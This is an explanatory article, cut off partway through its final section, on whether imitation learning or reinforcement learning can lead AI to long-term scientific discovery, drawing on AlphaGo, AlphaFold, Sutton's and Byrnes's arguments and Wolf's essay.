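# Imitation learning and reinforcement learning as routes to long-term scientific discovery

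## Imitation, reward and what counts as a discovery

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training an artificial neural network. In imitation learning, the network learns to produce what a demonstrator, usually a human, would produce. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge by imitation, learning to predict text that people wrote.

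Researchers disagree about how far imitation can go in science. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that discovery requires a way to evaluate what one has tried. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model that has stopped changing cannot imitate a person who keeps learning. Much of the disagreement depends on what imitation learning and reinforcement learning each do to a model.

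### Predicting text

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings that are often words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces this idea to Andrey Markov, who modelled language as a chain of dependent symbols before electronic computers existed, and to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 proposed predicting each character from a look-up table of what had followed the few characters before it.

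Modern models replace the table with a neural network. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, here written θ. Training changes the weights to make the following sum, the log loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token the human author wrote at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave that token beforehand. The loss at that position is 0.69 if the model gave the token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a well-trained model gives some probability to almost anything people write, including things they write very rarely.

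Next-token prediction is imitation learning in the technical sense. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define imitation learning as emulating an expert from demonstrations, without observing a reward. They treat next-token prediction as a case of behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which the learner just predicts the expert's next action. The "expert" need not be good at the task. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most language-model training is imitation learning, both the long initial phase on general text and the later fine-tuning on example answers. A model that has been trained to predict text but not yet trained with rewards is called a base model.

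Imitating a text is different from imitating the person who wrote it. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) notes that a passage may state a mathematical problem and its answer but leave out the derivation. The blogger shash42, in *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, makes the same complaint about scientific papers, which put the main insight in the abstract and drop the failed attempts that led to it. But to predict the answer without seeing the derivation, a model has to work the answer out somehow, and the log loss rewards it for doing so.

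A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still adapt to its input. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if a user defines an invented word, the model can use it correctly for the rest of the conversation, but a new conversation starts without that definition. The input also includes what the model has written so far, so the model can work through a problem in text and read its earlier steps while it writes later ones, and this working text is called a chain of thought.

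### Training on reward

Reinforcement learning aims at a different quantity, the average reward that the model's own attempts earn. The basic method, the policy gradient, changes the weights after each attempt as follows:

$$\Delta\theta \propto R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The task is $x$, the model's attempt is $y$, and $R(y)$ is the reward. The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make $y$ more probable. A positive reward moves them in that direction, a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction, and a reward of zero leaves them unchanged. Practical algorithms usually compare each reward with the average, so an ordinary attempt changes the weights little. If $y$ is human text instead of the model's attempt, and $R$ is always 1 because nothing judges the text, the formula becomes the imitation update.

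The formula also explains why imitation usually comes first. A network with random weights that tries to prove a theorem writes gibberish and gets no reward, so it learns nothing. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei describes how a model usually imitates people until some of its attempts succeed, then trains on its own attempts because its strengths differ from theirs.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common arrangement, a second network trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. For discovery, a more interesting source is a verifier, which is anything that scores an attempt without relying on the proposing model's own assessment, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests or a laboratory experiment. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using rewards from a verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents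 an open training recipe, introduced the name. For RLVR, the recipe used about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, and half gave instructions that a program could check the response against. A correct response earned 10 points and an incorrect one none, minus a penalty for drifting from the model that training had started from.

The gains were small. On a test of school mathematics, the model with 8 billion weights went from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the one with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%. These results are old and provide only weak evidence about the far larger RL runs that followed. The drift penalty matters more than these scores. Relaxing it usually lowered average scores across a wider range of tests, so the recipe worked best when the reward-trained model stayed fairly close to the model produced mostly by imitation.

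### The example of Go

Nearly everyone who writes about this question discusses the board game Go, because researchers could train Go programs with and without human examples and compare the results.

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, began with imitation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. They then copied the network and trained the copy by policy gradient on games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. They also trained another network to estimate who would win from any position.

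In a real game, AlphaGo combined these networks with a search that played out many possible continuations. It used the human-imitating network to propose moves for the search, because that network did this better than the reward-trained one, even though the reward-trained network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reward training concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo judged positions largely with an estimate based on the reward-trained network's games, which worked better than one based on the human-imitating network's games.

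In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that move 37 of the second game was so odd that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the chance of such a move at 1 in 10,000, a figure that reflects the program's model of human play. Imitation alone would therefore almost never have produced move 37, but AlphaGo's search and position estimates could raise a candidate that the human-move model ranked very low but had not ruled out. The page gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him his only victory, so humans can also find moves that are very improbable given the average of recorded play.

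AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned without any human games. The motive, according to Silver and Hassabis (2017) in *AlphaGo Zero*, was that for some problems human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. The program started from random play and generated 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. For comparison, they also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. This imitator was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations nobody had known.

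Even this program used a kind of imitation. At each position the search found better moves than the network would have chosen by itself, and the network learned, with a log loss, to copy the search. It was imitating a stronger version of itself, with the result of each game as a check. Search also made the program stronger in play. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the bare network, choosing moves without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about three games in four.

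AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules of each game. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and lost no games in a 100-game match against it. The same method worked for each game, but each game needed a separately trained network. A network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

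A program learning Go can easily get an exact score for its play, which is not possible in most of science. The rules are enough to simulate the game perfectly, and every finished game has an undisputed result. Because one side always wins, even random play produces some reward, so a program with no skill can start learning. AlphaGo Zero averaged about 19 complete games a second over three days of training. A biologist testing whether a drug works may wait years for one result, and it may be ambiguous.

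### Current models are hybrids

Today's leading language models resemble the first AlphaGo more than AlphaZero. Developers train them first to predict text and then by RL. In use, the models often search as well, either by writing long chains of thought in which they try and abandon approaches or by producing many attempts for a verifier to choose from. Hassabis writes that Google's latest Gemini models use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system for formal mathematics, joined a pretrained language model to AlphaZero's algorithm. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that AlphaProof learned briefly from human proofs and then generated over 100 million further proof steps by itself.

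For such systems, it is harder than it was for Go to tell what imitation and reinforcement learning each contributed. Reward training starts from weights that text prediction has already shaped, and the search works through proposals that come from both. The success of the whole system therefore does not by itself show where the new idea came from.

Imitation learning and RL have also begun to overlap. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a model that writes a chain of thought before predicting each token of ordinary text and earns a reward when the prediction matches what the author wrote, so the algorithm is RL but the target is still human text. Wulfmeier and colleagues infer a reward from human demonstrations and optimise that; with one coefficient set to zero, their method reduces to plain next-token prediction. Knowing that a lab used RL is therefore not enough to tell whether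 its model was rewarded for resembling people or for doing well on a test where something no person had written could score higher.

### Grades of discovery

"Discovery" covers achievements of very different kinds, and evidence about one may say little about another.

The most modest kind of discovery is a new answer to a posed problem, though finding one is often extremely hard. Move 37 is one example, and the discovery of Neptune is another. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet must be to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that spot on his first night of looking. Astronomers already knew the problem and how to test an answer.

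A new method is a way of working that solves problems beyond the one it was made for. The polymerase chain reaction, which Kary Mullis invented in 1983, copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times, and biologists now rely on it for tasks as different as diagnosing infections and identifying remains. A single test can show that a method works, but its value becomes clear only as people apply it to other problems.

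The highest grade of discovery is a new concept or field on which later work builds. Around 1830 Évariste Galois asked which polynomial equations can be solved by radicals, and his answer used groups of permutations. It was published in 1846, fourteen years after his death. Group theory grew into a branch of mathematics that physicists later used to classify crystals and particles, and no examiner in 1830 could have scored Galois's work for what it led to. Hassabis similarly distinguishes finding a new strategy for Go, as AlphaGo did, from true invention, which would mean creating a game as deep and as worthy of study as Go.

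The grades describe what a piece of work contributes, and one piece can reach several grades at once, as Galois's did. They don't measure how difficult the work is, how long it takes, or how much of it someone specified in advance. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement from the seventeenth century. This was long-horizon research, with many dependent steps before any final result, but the question and the standard of success were fixed before Wiles was born.

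Charles Darwin's work was also open-ended, meaning that its questions, concepts and standards of success developed along the way. Darwin began his first notebook on the change of species in 1837 and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, still without a sound account of heredity. Gregor Mendel's experiments, published in 1866, supplied the beginnings of one, but few biologists noticed them until 1900, and joining the two theories took several more decades. According to shash42, this makes training difficult because outside rewards for research arrive late and are noisy, so a scientist has to rely for long stretches on internal conviction and self-correction.

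Darwin had also changed in the meantime, and the judgement behind the *Origin* drew on eight years of classifying barnacles, among much else. The machine counterpart is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience, with new knowledge building on what was learned earlier in the process. A model might achieve this through further training of its weights, or perhaps by keeping notes and learning from them in context. Whether learning from notes in context can be enough is one of the main points in dispute.

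## The argument that discovery needs evaluation

Sutton's case against imitation concerns whether anything judges the new ideas a model produces, so it would apply even to a model that remembered everything. His talk *AI Creativity and Discovery*, for a 2026 workshop on AI in science, starts from an old joke about a referee's report. The report calls a piece of work novel and good, then adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton thinks the joke describes generative AI, including language, image and video models.

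### Novel or good

Generative models learn by supervised learning, which means training on examples that come with the desired output. In imitation learning, the examples are someone's behaviour. When a generative model writes, each step is partly random. Sutton argues that output that follows the training data is good because people or reality made the data good, while output that departs from the data is new but produced by chance, so there is no reason to expect it to be good. Sutton concludes that the output can be novel or good, but never both at once. This does no harm for most purposes. Someone who asks for a summary, for example, doesn't want anything new in it and calls any new material a hallucination. But Sutton considers the limitation devastating in science and mathematics.

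Sutton describes discovery as trying many things, seeing which work and keeping the best. He calls these steps variation, evaluation and selective retention, and finds them in evolution, the scientific method, animal learning, reinforcement learning and search. A generative model provides the variation, but its training leaves it "no way at runtime to evaluate what it generates", so good new ideas are lost along with the bad ones. A person can do the evaluation, for example by picking the best of ten pictures, in which case the person and the model make the discovery together. For fully autonomous discovery, the system itself needs a clear goal, such as checkmate or a finished proof.

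The claim that output is never both novel and good is the weaker part of this argument. A network that has learned how to add can correctly add two forty-digit numbers that nobody has added before, without copying an example or guessing. Sutton discussed a similar case, Olympiad mathematics, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in 2025. He said that generalisation means choosing well among several solutions that all fit the examples, and that finding the only answer to a problem does not qualify. He added that nothing in the training algorithm ensures good generalisation. But even if addition does not count as generalisation in this sense, the sum is still new and correct.

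Known ideas can also combine into something new and good. In the chapter *Universal Selection Theory*, Cziko (1995), whom Sutton credits, gives the example of table salt. Sodium reacts violently with water and chlorine is a deadly gas, but their compound has neither danger. A model that applies a technique from one field to a problem in another might likewise produce something with properties that neither had before. Cziko adds that nobody can predict those properties in detail from the parts, so the combination still has to be tested. Recombination is therefore a counterexample to the joke, but it doesn't refute Sutton's point that discovery needs evaluation.

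### Blind variation and selective retention

Sutton's three steps come from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who published them in 1960. *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (Campbell, 1997), published after his death, restates the scheme as requiring a way to introduce variation, a consistent selection process, and a way to preserve and reproduce what is selected. Campbell held that all genuine increases in knowledge depend on such a process, and that the variation must be blind. If explorers could foresee what they would find, they would be using knowledge they already had. A genuine increase goes beyond what they could foresee, so the attempts that succeed begin as blind as the ones that fail.

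Variation is partly informed and partly blind, and the blind part corresponds to discovery. Blind variation is not necessarily random. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he wrongly equated the two in earlier work, although Campbell never did. Sutton also says that a good scientist doesn't choose theories at random.

Simonton gives a formula for how creative an idea is to the person who has it:

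$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

Here $p$ is the initial probability that the person produces the idea, $u$ is how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ is how well the person knew its usefulness in advance. All three run from 0 to 1. An idea with $p = 0.1$, $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.5$ scores about 0.41. The score is zero if the idea was certain to occur, if it is useless, or if the person already knew it would work.

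The formula allows a low $p$ with a high $u$. AlphaGo's move 37 was both improbable and excellent, so it is a counterexample to Sutton's "never both," which requires improbable outputs to be useless. But the program's model of human play rated bad moves just as low, so its ratings alone could not distinguish move 37 from them. AlphaGo's search and position estimates could, which supports Sutton's claim that discovery needs evaluation.

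Cziko thinks Campbell went too far in requiring selection for every gain. A locksmith can make a key that fits well without trying a range of keys, by pushing a blank into the lock and filing it where the lock leaves marks. Backpropagation is similar because it uses a neural network's error to work out how each weight should change to reduce that error. Sutton agrees that backpropagation is deterministic and that its only variation comes from the random initial weights. Cziko keeps a narrower claim, that direct instruction can pass knowledge on but knowledge with new, unpredictable properties needs selection.

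Cziko also acknowledges that the theory can become true by definition, and Sutton's version has the same weakness. If "discovery" means a process that includes evaluation, then no achievement of a generative model could count against the argument. To make an empirical claim, Sutton has to say that learning from examples without evaluation will not produce results that are both new and good.

Another criticism is that the standard of evaluation can change during the work. Gabora (2013) argues that each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the criteria for judging the next, so one cannot treat them as rival candidates facing a common test. Darwin's scientific standards also developed during his work on species. Sutton's clear objective fits a game of Go much better than it fits this kind of research. *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* similarly accepts blind variation and selective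 retention as abstract principles, but objects to them as a detailed causal account of cultural change.

### Learning from experience

A year before the talk, David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton made a related argument about data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that human data will soon stop improving models in mathematics, coding and science, because models have already used, or soon will use, most of the data that could make a strong model better. New theorems and technologies also lie outside what people have written. Silver and Sutton want agents that act over months or years, observe what happens and learn from it.

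Models could also write more training data for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect a stronger learner to outgrow any fixed procedure for generating this data, and Sutton has since called the industry's reliance on it a big mistake. The evidence on whether such data harms models is mixed, as The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* notes. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors found that this happens when the new data replaces human data, but not when it accumulates alongside human data.

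Silver and Sutton also argue that the reward should be grounded, meaning that it measures the consequences of the model's actions. For health advice, it could measure the user's resting heart rate. If an expert instead reads the advice and rates it, the reward reflects the expert's opinion before anyone has followed the advice. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it limits the model, which cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. People can still provide a grounded reward, for instance by reporting whether a cake tasted good after eating it.

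Silver and Sutton expect a model without such contact with the world to become an echo chamber of existing knowledge. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments. This shows that someone had to collect new observations, but it need not have been the person with the new idea. Le Verrier used other people's records of Uranus to work out where Neptune was. A model that learned from published measurements could in principle do the same, though an astronomer would still have to look for the planet.

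In the interview with Patel, Sutton goes further and denies that imitation is even a good starting point. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a prior, a set of reasonable first guesses, so that it gets some answers right and can then learn from reward. Sutton replied that a prior has to be a guess about some truth, and that a language model has no goal and therefore no right thing to say. This reply is unconvincing once someone adds a goal. AlphaGo's human-imitating network did not have the goal of winning, but its suggestions still helped a search that did. Sutton also argued from history that although nothing prevents researchers from starting with human knowledge, those who do have always become attached to it and lost to methods that learn from experience and computation alone.

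Sutton also told Patel that animals have no basic learning process called imitation. He argued that squirrels learn about the world without going to school, and that a baby waving its arms has no examples of which muscles to move. The zebra finch supports his point about muscles. A young finch memorises an adult's song, but it then needs weeks of trial and error to find the movements that reproduce it. Yet the finch gets its target by imitating the adult, so imitation is not confined to people.

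Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic. The hunt has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation copies its elders and makes small changes. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error. Cultural learning may be a small part of a mammal's life, but science, which only humans do, depends on it. No scientist has done much without first learning what others had found.

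### What remains for models trained on reward

Sutton's talk includes AlphaZero, AlphaFold, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, among its examples of real discoverers. Claude Code runs on a language model, and The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) points out that including it conflicts with the talk's opening claim. The article resolves the conflict by separating the model from the system around it. In a coding agent, the language model proposes changes, a compiler and tests evaluate them, and the saved files keep the changes that pass. Sutton adds that developers have augmented some language models beyond supervised learning, and that the limitation applies to the extent that the models still depend on it.

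RLVR meets all three of Sutton's conditions during training. The model makes many attempts, the verifier scores them, and the updated weights keep some of what scored well. So his argument doesn't rule out a model discovering a proof technique during RLVR. After training, a model that attempts a theorem without a proof checker has only what training left in its weights, including any habit of checking its own steps. Sutton's limitation still applies when someone asks the model about the causes of a disease and no verifier ever scored it on anything similar, because it then relies much more on what it learned from text.

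The Context also raises a doubt about variation. A verifier can reward only attempts that the model makes, so reward training may just make the base model's better attempts more frequent, without reaching anything the base model would almost never try. In one of Cziko's examples, a thief guessing a bank card's four-digit PIN learns from a wrong guess only not to repeat it. In another, a farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser learns from each harvest whether to use more or less. A model facing one extremely hard problem, with a verifier that returns only pass or fail, is in the thief's position. If the training also includes easier problems, success on those changes the model's later attempts and may make a solution that was once too rare to find likely enough to appear. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

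### The AlphaFold objection

AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objected to its place on Sutton's list because DeepMind trained it mainly by supervised learning. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 132,000 structures that laboratories had determined over decades. When it runs, it gets no experimental feedback on whether a predicted shape is right. Yet it was highly accurate on a large sample of structures added to the public database after the cutoff for its training data. Those predictions were both novel and good, and they came from learning by example.

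One stage of AlphaFold's training resembles Sutton's three steps. DeepMind used a trained network to predict shapes for about 350,000 further sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these together with the experimental structures. This improved accuracy, but the network could reach high accuracy without it. The confidence score also came from supervised learning. DeepMind calculated it from the distances the network predicted within the protein, and the network had learned to predict these from known structures. So if this stage counts as evaluation, supervised learning can produce an evaluator.

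Sutton could take AlphaFold off the list on the grounds that answering one posed question many times is useful but not creative. Its predictions would still be a counterexample to the claim that supervised learning never gives results that are both new and good. They are weaker evidence about imitating people, because AlphaFold learned from measurements of nature and could pick up regularities that no biologist could state. Language models learn mainly from what people chose to write, which includes many measurements but also people's mistakes about them.

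### A learned critic

Human text contains a great deal of evaluation, from referee reports to corrected homework. A model can better predict whether a reviewer's next sentence will praise a proof or point out a gap if it can find the gap itself. So a model trained only to predict text can draft ten ideas, criticize each and continue with the one that best withstands its criticism. This process includes variation, evaluation and retention, so Sutton is wrong if he means that supervised learning leaves a model with no means of evaluation.

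Such a critic is what Campbell called a vicarious selector, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes as stored knowledge that screens new attempts before the environment tests them. Sight is another example, since it lets an animal avoid a cliff without first falling off it. A language model's critic relies on secondhand knowledge, because the model learned from criticism that people based on what they had learned from failed proofs and experiments.

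A critic of this kind predicts what a person would say about an idea, and people can be wrong. A model trained on what biologists wrote in the 1880s would have had little basis for rating Mendel's work highly, because those biologists hardly mentioned it. This is the limit that Silver and Sutton describe for human prejudgement. AlphaGo also learned to evaluate positions by making predictions, but it predicted who would win. Sutton approves of such learned evaluators. In the interview, he explains how a person can spend ten years building a company before any money arrives. The person learns to predict the eventual outcome, and each step that raises the prediction acts as a reward.

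The disagreement is therefore about what the critic has learned from. In mathematics, experts usually agree on whether a step is valid, so a critic trained on their writing can be right very often, but in a young field the experts may all share the same error. A model that criticises its own work is also not as good as a verifier, because the same weights produce both the idea and its evaluation, so the model may miss the same flaw twice.

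### Asking new questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, raises a problem that a better evaluator would not solve. His early 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* responds to a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of science into five or ten years. Wolf had always been a straight-A student, good at guessing where a professor was going, but he turned out to be a mediocre researcher who found it hard to question what the books said. He thinks current training produces the same kind of student. Tests such as Humanity's Last Exam reward correct answers to questions that someone has already answered, but breakthroughs come from questions that nobody had thought of or dared to ask.

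By this standard, move 37 was a straight-A answer to a question set by the rules of Go. Like Hassabis, Wolf would be more impressed by a machine that invented such a game. Fortune (2025) reported in June Wolf's view that the equivalent in science is asking truly original questions. Wolf also expected AI to produce proofs more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said in advance that they would not count as paradigm shifts. Success on famous open problems therefore does not refute the essay, although it has made Wolf's remark that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts out of date.

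Sutton proposes that people share their goals with AI systems, which can then search for ways to achieve them, whereas Wolf wants a system that might tell people their goal is the wrong one. A proof checker cannot reward a system for doing this, because it needs a statement to check. Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery missing from its training data, to see whether it starts asking the right questions, but admits that such a test is hard to build.

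Wolf's examples are less clear-cut than his essay implies. Wolf says Copernicus put the Sun at the centre against all the knowledge of the time, but Copernicus had mastered Ptolemy's astronomy, modelled his own book on Ptolemy's, and knew that some ancient writers had proposed a moving Earth. Wolf also cites CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier turned into a tool for editing genes. Biologists were already editing genes with other proteins that were harder to use, so part of the achievement was connecting a known goal with a recently understood mechanism. Einstein failed the entrance exam in Zurich, as Wolf says, but he was two years younger than the usual candidate and did well in mathematics and physics.

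Scientists generally start by imitating. They solve textbook problems by the textbook's method, repeat experiments whose results they know, and often take their first research question from a supervisor. Starting with imitation therefore does not rule out originality later, and Wolf's good student might still become an Einstein. But this does not show that imitation is enough, because doctoral students keep changing for years after their coursework ends, as failed experiments and arguments with colleagues alter which questions seem worth asking.

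## The argument that a fixed model cannot imitate a learner

A scientist's brain keeps changing during years of research, but a trained language model's weights normally do not. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that this difference stops a model from imitating a scientist for long. Training on human text can teach it to act like someone who has already learned a subject, but not to keep learning as that person would. Byrnes calls this a narrow point and warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or could never reach superintelligence.

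The post counts a system as a continual learner only if it has one rule for choosing its next action and another for permanently changing its weights so that later actions are better. AlphaZero and the human brain both qualify. Such a learner can start with no skill, become an expert, find strategies that nobody showed it, and use them to learn harder things. Byrnes thinks people who work on language models often reduce this to a memory problem that longer inputs or better notes would solve. But no set of notes could replace the twenty years of learning a 15-year-old needs to become a world expert.

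### The frozen copy of a game player

The main thought experiment uses a deep Q network, a program that Google DeepMind trained to play Atari games. IEEE Spectrum's *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch* describes a test on 49 games, including Breakout, in which the player moves a bat to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The program received the score and an 84-by-84-pixel image of the screen, but not the rules.

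A deep Q network estimates $Q_\theta(s,a)$, the future score it can expect if it makes move $a$ in situation $s$. After a move, it compares the estimate with what happened and changes its weights. In simplified form, the update is:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\right]\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the number of points just scored, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes points scored further in the future count for less. If the move went better than expected, the bracket is positive and the estimate rises. This method is called temporal-difference learning. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so skill builds up over millions of updates.

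Suppose researchers record a deep Q network's play over its first million steps, as it goes from random moves to fairly good ones. They train a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, to predict each next move from the record so far. Then they freeze the transformer's weights and have it play the moves it predicts. It may copy the skill levels in the record well. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving over the next 10 million moves, until it played far better than any play in the record.

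The real network would probably keep improving. In Breakout, it eventually learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and bounce the ball behind the bricks. If the record ended before the first tunnel, a faithful imitation of the learning process should still discover tunnelling later. Byrnes thinks a frozen transformer would not discover it, even if its input could hold all 10 million moves. Researchers have tried similar experiments, called algorithm distillation, but he disputes that they worked.

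The experiment involves two learning algorithms. The first trains the transformer to predict moves and stops when the researchers freeze the transformer's weights. The second is temporal-difference learning, which the frozen transformer is supposed to imitate using only its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates while processing an input. These activations would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes in the other network.

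### Why an ideal imitator would succeed

Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits an initial weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more. One of these programs is the deep Q network's own code, with its update rule. Byrnes therefore accepts that Solomonoff induction would imitate the network correctly, including its later improvement.

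A standard theorem limits how much the method loses by not knowing the right program in advance:

$$\text{expected extra log loss, summed over all predictions} \;\le\; \ell \ln 2$$

If the code is 80,000 bits (10 kilobytes) long, the total extra loss is at most about 55,000, however long the game lasts. That averages 0.055 per move over a million moves and 0.0055 over ten million. The ideal imitator soon predicts almost as well as someone who has the code, so the goal of imitation doesn't rule out copying a learner. But no computer can perform Solomonoff induction, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish.

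A transformer is limited to a much narrower set of possibilities. Each setting of its weights defines a fixed calculation from the input to the next move, and training looks for the setting that best matches the data. Even with unlimited data, the best match may be poor once the network being imitated has gone through millions more updates. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run those steps and change actual weights. But that means running the learning algorithm itself, which is no longer imitation learning.

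He applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics well covered in its training data. But it cannot imitate Joe's learning well enough to follow him through years of building a field that nobody has written about.

Byrnes accepts that a fixed model might imitate a learner for very short periods. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer layer can do the equivalent of one step of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, on a simple regression problem, and that several layers can do several steps. Byrnes therefore thinks future models might match what a group of human geniuses could work out in a minute, but people rarely build and absorb a new concept that quickly.

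### The sealed data centre and the linear algebra test

Amodei has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines sealing such a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world for its inhabitants but no outside contact. Real geniuses would develop new fields of science and new schools of philosophy in that time. Byrnes thinks language models with fixed weights would produce nothing comparable, however long their inputs, whereas Amodei has suggested that longer inputs might be enough.

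The commenter Levoso objects that this describes a failure of language models, not of imitation learning. If sealed humans keep learning and sealed models do not, the models are imitating humans badly, and a better imitator might do better. The objection is fair. Nobody has sealed such a data centre, and the thought experiment gives no independent evidence of what would come out of it. But it does identify the ability in dispute, which is to keep building on one's own discoveries without new human text.

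Researchers could run the linear algebra test by training a language model on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its input and ask difficult questions that the books do not directly answer, to see whether it could develop the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not. The subject consists of connected concepts, such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, and a textbook sentence usually relates one unfamiliar concept to another.

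A human student also understands little of these sentences at first. Over weeks of study her brain changes, and she begins to understand both the book and her own notes. If she could send the notes back to her earlier self, they would not help much, because they would be another textbook to study. For the same reason, Byrnes expects the model to fail even with the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing matrices in the nineteenth century.

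Nobody had run this test when he proposed it, although models trained only on older text come close to it. His evidence was indirect. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, as one would expect if models can only use concepts from their training. Models also struggle with unusual private software whose many interacting parts aren't described on the internet. Mathematicians also seemed to agree that models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks.

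The remark about mathematics dates from spring 2026, and the field has changed quickly since. By August, the mathematician Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, was discussing ten major problems that OpenAI had just solved. One solution was the first construction of a non-sofic group, which settled one of the most important open questions in group theory. Gowers noted that models can both find counterexamples and prove difficult statements, but he did not think they had overtaken all humans in every aspect of mathematics. Solving a famous problem does not necessarily require a new framework, so these results do not directly test the prediction about linear algebra. But they do show that even if models are limited to known concepts, they can still produce a great deal of new mathematics.

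It is also hard to say in advance what counts as new to a model. A comment on *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* points out that models can combine features that never appeared together in training. So blaming a failure on material outside the training data explains it only if one could have predicted the failure. A reader similarly asked Byrnes why his argument would not have ruled out, ten years earlier, models that do eight-hour programming tasks. He replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of nonstop reading, could do these tasks without learning anything new. This is plausible, but he could explain almost any success in the same way. The linear algebra test is more useful because he predicts the result before anyone has seen it.

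### Which claims the argument supports

A reader asked whether the post was only about base models or also about models trained with rewards. Byrnes admitted that he had mixed several beliefs together, and listed five.

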